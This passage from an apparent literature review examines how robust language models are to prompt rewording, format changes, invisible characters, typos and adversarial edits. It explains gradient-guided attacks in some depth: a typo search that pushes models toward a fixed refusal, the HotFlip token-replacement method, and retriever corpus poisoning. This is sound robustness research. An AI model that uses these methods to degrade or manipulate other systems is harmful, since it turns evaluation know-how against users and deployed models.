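The range from the lowest to the highest accuracy across sampled formats falls between an average-case and a worst-case measure. Suppose 49 of 50 formats give an accuracy of 80% and one gives 30%. The average is 79%, but the range is 50 points wide. A wide range therefore doesn't show that a user is likely to pick a bad format by chance. Sampling more formats can only widen the range.

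### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Both of those studies tested models that are now old, and their results also depend on how the experimenter scores answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that rigid scoring had produced much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, which differed in their instructions, option labels and way of asking for a response.

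The older method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable option as its answer. This can go wrong when the model would naturally begin with words such as "The answer is", because it may then give little probability to any of the bare options, and small differences between them determine which is chosen. With this method, changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Hua and colleagues also let the models write freely and had a second language model, the judge, check whether each response matched the correct answer.

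For Google's Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under the older method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracy, but this can't be right, because 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The mistake is probably in the range, since a second judge model gave almost the same standard deviation as the first.

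This is convincing evidence that the scoring method caused most of the spread in accuracy, but weaker evidence that the answers themselves were stable. Human annotators checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under 12 templates. Their verdict was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions. It was the same for 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. So 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions changed between right and wrong, even though the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

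If each of the 12 templates independently produced a deviating verdict only 2.6% of the time, 27% of the questions would still have mixed verdicts. Some of these deviations may be run-to-run variation. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding and assumed that it made the outputs deterministic, so they had no figure for how often verdicts change when the same template is run again.

Their results on rankings are mixed too. They measured how closely the order of the models matched between templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the four open models, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge when the judge replaced the older method, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Adding three commercial models brought the GPQA figure to 0.90, but a ranking is easier to preserve when it includes models of clearly different strength. The choice of template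 can still change the order of similar models on hard questions.

So the claim that a trivial edit can change individual answers still holds, but wide accuracy spreads from rigid scoring are a doubtful guide to what a user would see. Changes in output format can still be real failures, though. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five compact models 150 queries at temperature zero. When a prompt asked for a bare label, rewording it without changing its content could make the model answer in conversational prose instead. A human would still find the right answer in that prose, but a program that expects a single word may not.

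### Newer tests of rewording

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation. The researchers had another model reword the instructions in three ways, keeping all rules, thresholds and permitted answers the same. On 1,000 tasks, the rewordings preserved 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the original "exposed" or "not exposed" labels. The response format was fixed, so mistakes in extracting the answer are unlikely to explain the changed labels. Most changes were between neighbouring levels of exposure, as one would expect from near-ties. How many of the changes are due to the rewording depends on how often the original instructions would produce a different label on a second run.

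*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compares about 6,000 runs with reworded questions to about 6,000 reruns of identical ones, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions asked for product recommendations, such as the "best CRM" or the "top CRM" (software for managing customer contacts). The researchers scored the similarity of two brand lists by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share two brands score 2/8, or 0.25. Cosmetic rewordings averaged 0.288, which was lower than the average for reruns of the same question. These assistants retrieve documents before they answer, so a changed word may alter what they retrieve as well as how the model processes the question.

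In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers measured how often four models chose a particular subject when asked which of several problems they would deal with first. They reworded 262 prompts and ran each version four times on each model. The rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in any model's average rate, though changes to individual answers may have cancelled out.

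### When the changes all point the same way

They do not always cancel. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, measured whether harmless edits push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. Let $M(x)$ be one of these values for a prompt $x$, for example the logit of the label "yes", and let $x'$ be a randomly edited copy. The systematic shift is the average change over many such copies:

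$$\mathbb{E}\left[M(x') - M(x)\right]$$

Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 0.5, and random edits change the lead with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the changes average zero and follow a bell curve, only 0.6% of edits reverse the label. If the edits instead lower the lead by 0.4 on average, 31% reverse it, even though the standard deviation is the same.

The calculation showing that random signs cancel in images assumed that every change was as likely to raise the score as to lower it. That need not be true of an unusual separator or hidden character. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to conflict with earlier work on random perturbations. They attribute the difference to the models' internal features, which varied mainly in four or five directions per task. With so few directions, random effects have much less room to cancel.

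The experiments covered three open models on classification tasks, with 200 random edits per example. Format edits changed the structure of the prompt, and text edits added hidden characters, markup or typos. A correction fitted afterwards predicts the shift an edit causes from the model's internal features and subtracts it. The table shows averages over the tasks. The loss and the change on clean prompts are relative to balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

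| Model | Edits | Loss of accuracy | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

A correction could recover this much only if the effect of the edits were partly predictable. But the shift differs from prompt to prompt, and subtracting the same constant everywhere worked much less well. On one task, it raised Llama's accuracy on edited prompts by 11.1 points but lowered it on clean prompts by 10.1. Results from the more flexible correction also varied a great deal, and Llama's low average for format edits includes tasks on which that correction made performance worse.

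Zhou and colleagues kept only the tasks where the edits lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so the losses are not typical of all tasks. They also used base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and read the answer from the logits of the first token. Hua and colleagues criticised a similar scoring method, so the losses may be smaller for a chat model that can answer in its own words.

*When Punctuation Matters*, by Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, compared four methods for making models less sensitive to prompts, using eight models and 52 tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, brought no consistent improvement in that comparison, even when the training data included varied prompts.

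### Where the generated text changes

When rounding errors make two outputs differ, the first differing token is easy to find. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on MATH500, outputs in BF16 often diverged early. With more precise formats, the few divergences usually came much later and had less chance to affect the answer. The first differing token shows where the change begins, but not which parts of the later text change in meaning.

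Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, argue that edits to a prompt tend to damage a few important segments of the output, such as a name or a conclusion. They used this idea to develop a training method for models that summarise articles. The method splits the outputs for the unedited and edited articles into segments at punctuation marks, matches segments with similar internal representations, and penalises the largest differences most. They report results for whole summaries and do not count where the changes occurred, so the results test the training method but not the claim that the damage is concentrated in a few segments.

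Their measurements do show that a summary's wording can change a lot while its quality score barely moves. In one comparison, they trained a small summariser called BART-base with an existing robustness method, SMART, and had another model paraphrase the news articles. The word-level edit distance between the summaries of the original and paraphrased articles was 88% of the maximum, but ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell by only 1.8%. The two summaries could still differ in content, because each can overlap with a different part of the reference. Their similarity in meaning, measured separately, was 0.58, compared with 0.94 when the edits to the articles were typos and deleted words.

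## Typos and random characters in questions

Typos, scrambled letters and inserted characters damage the words of a prompt and usually change the tokens too, whereas extra spaces and changed separators leave the words intact. In 2017, Belinkov and Bisk found that misspellings and scrambled letters badly degraded the output of neural translation systems. Some current language models can still solve problems in text that a human could hardly read, while others lose half their correct answers to a handful of typos. The size of the drop depends largely on whether someone selected the typos to cause errors.

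### Invisible characters after every letter

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried to make cheating in online exams harder by changing questions in a way that people cannot see but that spoils a chatbot's answer when a student pastes the question in. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which print nothing themselves. The researchers inserted one, two or three of these, drawn at random, after every letter, space and punctuation mark. With one insertion per character, the word "the" becomes six tokens, three for the letters and three for the noise, and a 200-character question ends up at an edit distance of 200 from the original.

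They tested the method on the roughly 1,300 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 primary-school maths word problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the number of invisible characters after each visible one. In "thinking" mode, the Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
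| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The method protects against cheating with some models but hardly works on DeepSeek-Reasoner, which still solved 70.6% of the problems when three quarters of the characters were noise. On 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese coding site, the same level of noise lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 40.8.

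Larger models generally did better, but not as consistently as Zhuo and colleagues claim. With one insertion, Qwen3-14B scored 11.7%, below Qwen3-8B (18.8%) and Qwen3-4B (15.1%). Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower than Qwen3-4B, although it did slightly better on clean problems. The comparison between families is imperfect because DeepSeek and Qwen received instructions in Chinese, while Llama received them in English.

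Accuracy depended heavily on how varied the noise was. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the researchers inserted the same invisible character everywhere, but only 2.2% when they drew from all 256 invisible characters, which matches the result for the condition with three insertions. Visible characters did more harm than invisible ones. Asterisks alone lowered accuracy about as much as the full set of invisible characters.

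Inserting one "A" after each character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, lower than inserting two. The tokenizer often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, so the model had no separate noise token to ignore. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, one "A" no longer reduced accuracy more than two.

### Splitting words without adding noise

The insertions break every word into single letters and mix those letters with meaningless tokens. To measure the effect of the splitting alone, Zhuo and colleagues fed the unaltered problems to the models one character per token. Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Scores fell more for the smaller models, from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B.

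For the large models, most of the drop in score comes from the noise tokens. Llama-3.1-70B lost about 5 points when the words were only split into pieces, and about 84 when each piece was also followed by an invisible character.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested split words on a wider range of tasks. A tokenizer normally splits a given word in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, "unhappiness" could also be split into "unh", "app" and "iness". The letters stay the same, so the edit distance is zero, but the model receives different vectors. The paper compared the standard tokenisation with a random one and with a split into single characters. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points for ARC-Challenge and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

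| Model | Test | Standard | Random | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 86.4 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 76.2 | −14.1 | −22.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | ARC-Challenge | 77.0 | −37.4 | −44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.7 | −3.7 | −7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 68.2 | −11.6 | −24.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | MMLU | 59.5 | −16.3 | −29.1 |

These three models are about the same size, so size can't explain why one lost 2 points and another 37. Even Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.8 points with random tokenisation and 26.6 with single characters on Winograd, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. The ability to put split words back together seems to depend on the task and how a model was trained, and a result from one model family is weak evidence about another.

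### Reading the noisy text

Zhuo and colleagues first guessed that a model answers a question in which half the tokens are noise as a careful human might. It would notice the pattern, skip every second character, copy the rest into a clean version of the problem, and solve that. They sorted the responses of Qwen3-30B (not thinking, one insertion per character) by whether the model wrote out a clean version.

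The model wrote a correct clean version of 22.4% of the problems and solved 93% of those. For another 44.9%, it wrote a version with mistakes or omissions and solved 28% of them. It wrote no clean version for the remaining 32.7% and solved 33% of them. A faulty rewrite was therefore no better than going straight to the answer. These figures alone don't show that rewriting helps, because the problems a model can copy correctly may be the ones it can read anyway.

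In a second experiment, which is better evidence, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example of a rewrite raised it to 78.8%. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 16.2%, and the example raised it to 50.8%. Much of Llama's drop in accuracy therefore came from not using an ability it had. But with three insertions, Qwen3-30B reached only 8.5% even with the example.

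When Qwen3-30B rewrote the text, it produced "the" as a single ordinary token instead of copying it one letter at a time, even when the worked example spelled its answer out letter by letter. This contradicts the original guess. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers the meaning internally before it writes the clean version. The observation implies that the model has identified the word by the time it writes it, but not that it has understood the whole problem by then. A model that produced ordinary tokens throughout its training would probably do so here anyway.

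Tests with longer texts are also evidence against the idea that models skip noise by a fixed rule, since such a rule should work as well on the thousandth character as on the tenth. The researchers put an irrelevant story about an arcade game player before each problem. Without noise, the longest version, about 200 words, barely changed the accuracy of Qwen3-30B in thinking mode (95.6% without the story and 96.1% with it). With one invisible character after each character, adding the story lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%.

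To produce this result, the extra noise must also make the problem itself harder to read, because misreading the story alone would not matter. Zhuo and colleagues compared the model's internal states for clean and noisy text and found that they became less similar as the text grew longer. They also found that some attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between positions, mostly picked out the real characters. Both findings are consistent with a learned, imperfect filter, but neither experiment switched those heads off to test whether the model needs them.

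### Misspelt and shuffled words

A 2026 revision of the study adds two methods that, unlike invisible characters, change the letters of a word or their order. The typo method substitutes, deletes or inserts characters in a chosen share of the words, for example by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or "a" with "@". The shuffle method randomly reorders the letters within a word. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent when 30% or all of the words are affected.

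| Model | Typos, 30% | Typos, all | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 5.5 | 83.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 1.5 | 57.5 | 7.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points when every word was scrambled. Typos were much worse for every model, most plausibly because they destroy information. A scrambled word still has all its letters, and in a sentence about buying apples, those letters could spell few words that fit. Typos replace or remove letters, and when every word has lost some, the context is not enough to recover them. Wrong answers at that level are not always model errors, because the text may no longer specify the problem.

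Zhuo and colleagues also suggest that shuffling does little harm because of rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order that treats nearby positions similarly. They did not test this explanation against models with another encoding.

Models rank differently under different types of noise, so robustness to noise isn't a single trait. Llama-3.1-70B scored 10.0% on questions with invisible characters, far below Qwen3-30B's 43.4%, but it scored higher than Qwen3-30B when 30% of the words had typos. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. With 70% of the words shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 88.2% in thinking mode and 76.0% without it, but with all words shuffled, it scored 58.0% in thinking mode and 71.6% without it.

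The effect of typos also depends on the task. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as the rate of typos rose, but that typos had no clear effect on GPQA, where a few models even improved slightly. This may be because models with little grasp of such difficult questions have few correct answers to lose, so stable accuracy on a very hard test is weak evidence of robustness.

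### Random punctuation

In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) added visible noise to maths problems without changing the words, by inserting full stops, commas and other punctuation marks at random places. The number of marks was 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words, so a 50-word problem received 5, 15 or 25 of them. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Llama-3.1-8B, the best of these models on GSM8K, fell from 82.3% to 77.0% at the highest noise level. Gemma-2-2B fell from 49.7% to 35.6%, and Zephyr-7B from 23.3% to 10.1%. For most of the models, these losses are mild compared with those from typos, which fits the idea that lost letters cause most of the harm.

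The attack success rates look much worse than the drops in accuracy. For Mistral-7B, the attack success rate averaged 39.7% over the three noise levels, while accuracy fell by an average of only 3.5 points, from 42.1% to 38.6%. Both figures can be right if many answers also changed from wrong to right. Of every 100 problems, Mistral solved about 42 without noise. If it lost 39.7% of those, or about 17, it must have gained about 13 that it had previously got wrong to end up at 38.6%.

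A random comma is very unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic, so most of the 13 gains probably reflect unstable answers, and the same instability must account for some of the 17 losses. Abedin and colleagues report no results from rerunning the clean problems, which would show how much is ordinary run-to-run variation. Their scoring script also made errors, missing a correct answer in 9% of the 100 Mistral responses that were checked manually.

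### Sampled edits and searched edits

*Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) concludes that language models are quite robust to common errors, while *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that they are not. Both studies tested typos and word replacements, but they chose the edits differently and measured different outcomes.

Singh and colleagues damaged texts with random edits. They applied up to five kinds of edit in succession, including keyboard slips, scanning errors and swapped words, and discarded results that shared too few words with the original. They then represented each clean and damaged text as a single vector, called an embedding, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction. For film reviews and an embedding model from OpenAI, the average similarity was 0.98 after one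 kind of edit and 0.94 after five.

Models do not answer questions in this test, and high similarity does not guarantee a correct answer. One of the edits replaced words with their antonyms, which can reverse the meaning of a review. An embedding that barely changes in that case is insensitive to meaning rather than robust. BERT scored just as high as the OpenAI model, at 0.99 and 0.95. Yet in the *Adv-BERT* experiments, which used different texts, ten randomly placed typos more than halved BERT's accuracy at classifying sentiment.

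The general claim also fails on Singh and colleagues' own data. LLaMa 3 reached only 0.83 and 0.70 on the film reviews, and it fell to 0.11 and below on short sentences by learners of English. They suspected that the shortness of the texts caused the drop, and LLaMa did improve when they combined up to ten sentences.

A further experiment, in which GPT-4 corrected learners' sentences, supports them better. On one of two test sets, GPT-4 scored 64.9, slightly above the best earlier system's 64.7. Human annotators preferred its corrections to those by humans in 73% of judgements. GPT-4 could evidently make sense of ordinary mistakes, at least when its task was to look for them.

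Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on real tasks, but they searched for edits that lowered it. They edited only the instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive or negative", not the reviews. Each edited instruction applied to the whole test set, so one bad wording could cause hundreds of wrong answers. The search tried edits, measured accuracy and kept those that lowered it most, without using gradients. This took about 100 passes through the data for each instruction.

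The two methods that replaced words lowered performance by an average of 31% and 33% across tasks and models, relative to the clean instruction. The two that introduced typos lowered it by 21% and 17%. Across all seven methods, performance fell by an average of 69% for Vicuna-13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4.

The gap between the average loss and the worst loss found grows with the number of edits tried. Suppose the loss from a random edit follows a bell curve with an average $\mu$ of 2 points and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5. The largest loss among $k$ independent edits is then, on average,

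$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where $c_k$ is about 1.5 for 10 edits and 2.5 for 100. A tester who reports the average finds a loss of 2 points. One who tries 100 edits and reports the worst finds 14.5. They have tested the same model with the same kind of edit, and both reports are accurate.

Part of the larger figure may not carry over to new questions. If the search tests edits on the same questions as the final evaluation, it will favour edits that happen to lower performance on those questions. This matters most for small test sets, and one of the 13 that Zhu and colleagues used has only 71 examples.

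Experiments with transferred edits show how much the search contributes. Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging instructions found on one model and gave them to another, so the typos and replaced words were not selected for their effect on the second model. Edits found on three other models lowered ChatGPT's performance by 3% to 6%, averaged over the seven methods, while edits found on ChatGPT itself lowered it by 18%. Running the search on GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they reused the edits from ChatGPT, and GPT-4's 8% drop is therefore also a transferred result. They acknowledge that GPT-4's apparent robustness may be due to weak transfer.

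The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One samples random edits and measures whether a vector changes, while the other searches for the most damaging edits and measures whether answers are correct. A fair comparison would use the same models, questions and number of typos, and change only how the typos are chosen.

### Typos selected for their effect

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, come close to this. They allowed only slips that a hurried typist might make, namely a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. Their method raises the probability that the model will respond to the question with a fixed sentence $T$, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It does this by minimising the loss

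$$\mathcal{L}(T \mid Q) = -\log p(T \mid Q)$$

where $Q$ is the edited question. Each round has three steps. The method first computes the gradient of the loss and keeps the words where it is largest. It then makes a batch of copies of the question, each with one random slip in one of those words. Finally, it runs the model on every copy and keeps the one with the lowest loss. One round adds one typo, and the next round starts from the edited question.

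The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

| Model | No typos | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |

With eight typos, Mistral-7B lost more than half its correct answers. The search for typos optimizes for refusals, and the wrong answers are a side effect. A search that optimized directly for wrong answers might reduce accuracy further with the same number of typos.

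For comparison, Gan and colleagues also chose words, letters and typing errors at random. They don't state how many random typos they used, but it was presumably four, because they compare the results with those for four selected typos. The second set of questions, BBH, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Test | No typos | Random typos | Four selected typos |
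|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 50.0 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-7B | BBH | 42.4 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| Vicuna-33B | GSM8K | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | BBH | 52.1 | 52.2 | 42.5 |

The average loss over the six rows is 1.3 points for random typos and 11.3 for selected ones. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the random typos did slightly less damage (39.2% accuracy) than a single selected typo (38.6%). This comparison of random and selected typos is the clearest evidence that much of the disagreement about robustness comes from how researchers pick their edits. Someone who tested Gemma-7B only with random typos would have concluded that they hardly affect it.

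Gan and colleagues selected the typos for Vicuna-33B by searching on Mistral-7B, yet Vicuna lost about as much accuracy as the models they attacked directly. In *PromptRobust*, edits lost most of their effect when transferred to another model. A likely reason for the difference is that the selected typos fell mainly on words any model needs to answer the question. Nouns made up 48.9% of the edited words, and small grammatical words were rare. Typos placed at random sometimes fall on words like "the", where they have little effect.

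If so, part of the gap between 1.3 and 11.3 points comes from putting typos in important words, which an attacker could do without gradients or any access to the model. Gan and colleagues did not test random typos restricted to nouns and verbs, which would measure that part.

The search selected extra spaces more often than any other typo. One proposed explanation is that consecutive spaces are rare in training text. An extra space is also the edit a human is least likely to notice.

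### Commercial and newer models

Gan and colleagues also tested the typos selected for Mistral-7B on two commercial models, using 100 questions from each test set. On GSM8K, eight typos lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. They attribute GPT-4's small loss to a human-like grasp of language. But the typos were selected for a much weaker model, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would handle typos selected for GPT-4.

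*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that commercial frontier models scored higher than open ones on average but lost about as many points when the prompt changed. Changes to the surface of the text lowered scores the most, while paraphrases by another language model had little effect and sometimes raised scores.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) also runs its typo tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with 100 questions per test set. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%. With typos at the study's severity level of 0.1, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was only 70%. Step-by-step reasoning gave no consistent advantage on the other three test sets. This matches the mixed results for thinking mode in Zhuo and colleagues' tests.

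Typos can push responses in a particular direction when a question has no single right answer. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B to recommend films and to rate how appropriate it was to share certain information in education. Grammar changes had minimal effects, but typos moved the recommendations towards more generic films with higher ratings and made the models more restrictive about sharing information. The shifts went in the same direction in all three models, so they would not average out over many users who make typos.

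All these tests of commercial models used random typos or typos selected on another model. No one appears to have published an experiment that searches for harmful typos directly on a 2026 frontier model, so the gap Gan and colleagues measured on small open models remains unmeasured on frontier models.

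## Random and gradient-chosen tokens at the same positions

The selected typos in Gan and colleagues' tests did far more damage than random ones, but they also fell on more important words. Chan and colleagues removed this difference by replacing whole tokens at the same positions twice, once with random tokens and once with tokens chosen using gradients in a version of the HotFlip attack. Only the choice of replacement could affect the result.

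### Estimating the effect of a replacement

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own entry and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the one-hot vector $x$ by the embedding table $E$ picks out the token's row, just as a lookup would. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026) that the multiplication has a derivative, unlike a lookup.

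Replacing token $a$ by token $b$ lowers entry $a$ of the vector from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. If the loss keeps following its current slopes, it changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

Because $e = xE$, raising entry $b$ by a small amount moves the embedding by that amount times $e_b$. The chain rule then gives $\partial L / \partial x_b = e_b \cdot \nabla_e L$, and likewise for $a$, so

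$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

The term with $e_a$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so an attacker can rank the whole vocabulary there by multiplying the embedding table by the gradient and sorting the results.

A made-up example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the loss depends on one token's embedding $(u, v)$ as $L = 4u + v - u^2$. The gradient is then $(4 - 2u,\ 1)$. The current token $a$ is at $(1, 0)$, where the loss is 3 and the gradient is $(2, 1)$. There are three candidates.

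| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| c | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | (3.5, 0) | 5 | −1.25 |

The estimate orders b and c correctly but ranks d first, even though d would lower the loss and so help the model. It uses a constant slope of 2, but the loss's actual slope falls to zero at $u = 2$ and is negative beyond that. The error is $(u-1)^2$, which is 1 for b and 6.25 for d, so the estimate is least reliable for distant tokens.

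Attackers therefore often use the estimates only to shortlist tokens, then run the model on each shortlisted token to find its true loss. Here, a shortlist of two would contain d and b, and the attacker would choose b after checking both. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the same two steps.

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens on a real model. They attacked dense retrievers, which are search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The gradient's top-ranked token was the best replacement 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess from the roughly 30,000 tokens would be among the ten best about once in 3,000 tries, so the gradient is very informative even though its top-ranked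 token is usually not the best.

### The original test on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues developed HotFlip to edit single characters. They attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The attack could substitute, insert or delete up to 10% of the characters, and it kept the ten most promising sets of edits at each step. For more than 90% of the articles, it found a version that the classifier mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. When the classifier needed only more than 50% confidence in the wrong label, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one example, changing a single letter in "mood" caused the classifier to move a sentence about Soweto from World to Science/Technology.

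An attacker who queried the classifier with random character changes did much worse than one who used gradients. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Training on random changes also gave little protection against HotFlip. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of articles against a model with ordinary training, 95.63% against one trained on random character changes, and 69.32% against one trained on HotFlip's own substitutions. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same pattern with images. Training on changes with random signs gave almost no protection against changes whose signs came from the gradient.

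HotFlip was far less effective on whole words when the new word had to preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace function words. With one or two replacements, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Chan and colleagues set no such conditions, so their replacement tokens need not fit the sentence.

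### The matched comparison

Chan and colleagues took 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and randomly picked 5% or 30% of the token positions in each. At each chosen position, the attack used the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens estimated to increase NLL the most. It then ran the model with each of these tokens in place and kept the one that gave the highest NLL, if that was higher than with the original token. Wherever the attack replaced a token, the control instead used a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

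In a 128-token passage, 30% is 38 positions, so the attack needs 1,900 forward passes to check its candidates. Checking GPT-2's entire vocabulary at each position would take about 1.9 million.

A full HotFlip attack would also use the gradient to choose the positions. The HotFlip search in a 2026 appendix to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* does this by picking the best pair of position and token at each step. With the same budget, such an attack could do more damage than Chan and colleagues measured.

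The table shows their results for all six models. In each cell, the first number is for random tokens and the second for gradient-chosen ones.

| Model | NLL, 5% | NLL, 30% | Output divergence, 5% | Output divergence, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 / 5.38 | 8.52 / 11.03 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 / 5.07 | 8.41 / 9.87 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 / 5.03 | 8.35 / 10.68 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
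| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 / 4.89 | 8.29 / 10.34 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 / 4.81 | 8.87 / 10.09 | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 / 4.48 | 8.61 / 9.80 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.57 / 0.62 |

The smallest GPT-2 has an NLL of 3.92 on clean text. At 5%, random tokens raised it by 0.89 and gradient-chosen tokens raised it by 1.46, or 1.6 times as much. At 30%, the increases were 4.60 and 7.11, a ratio of 1.5.

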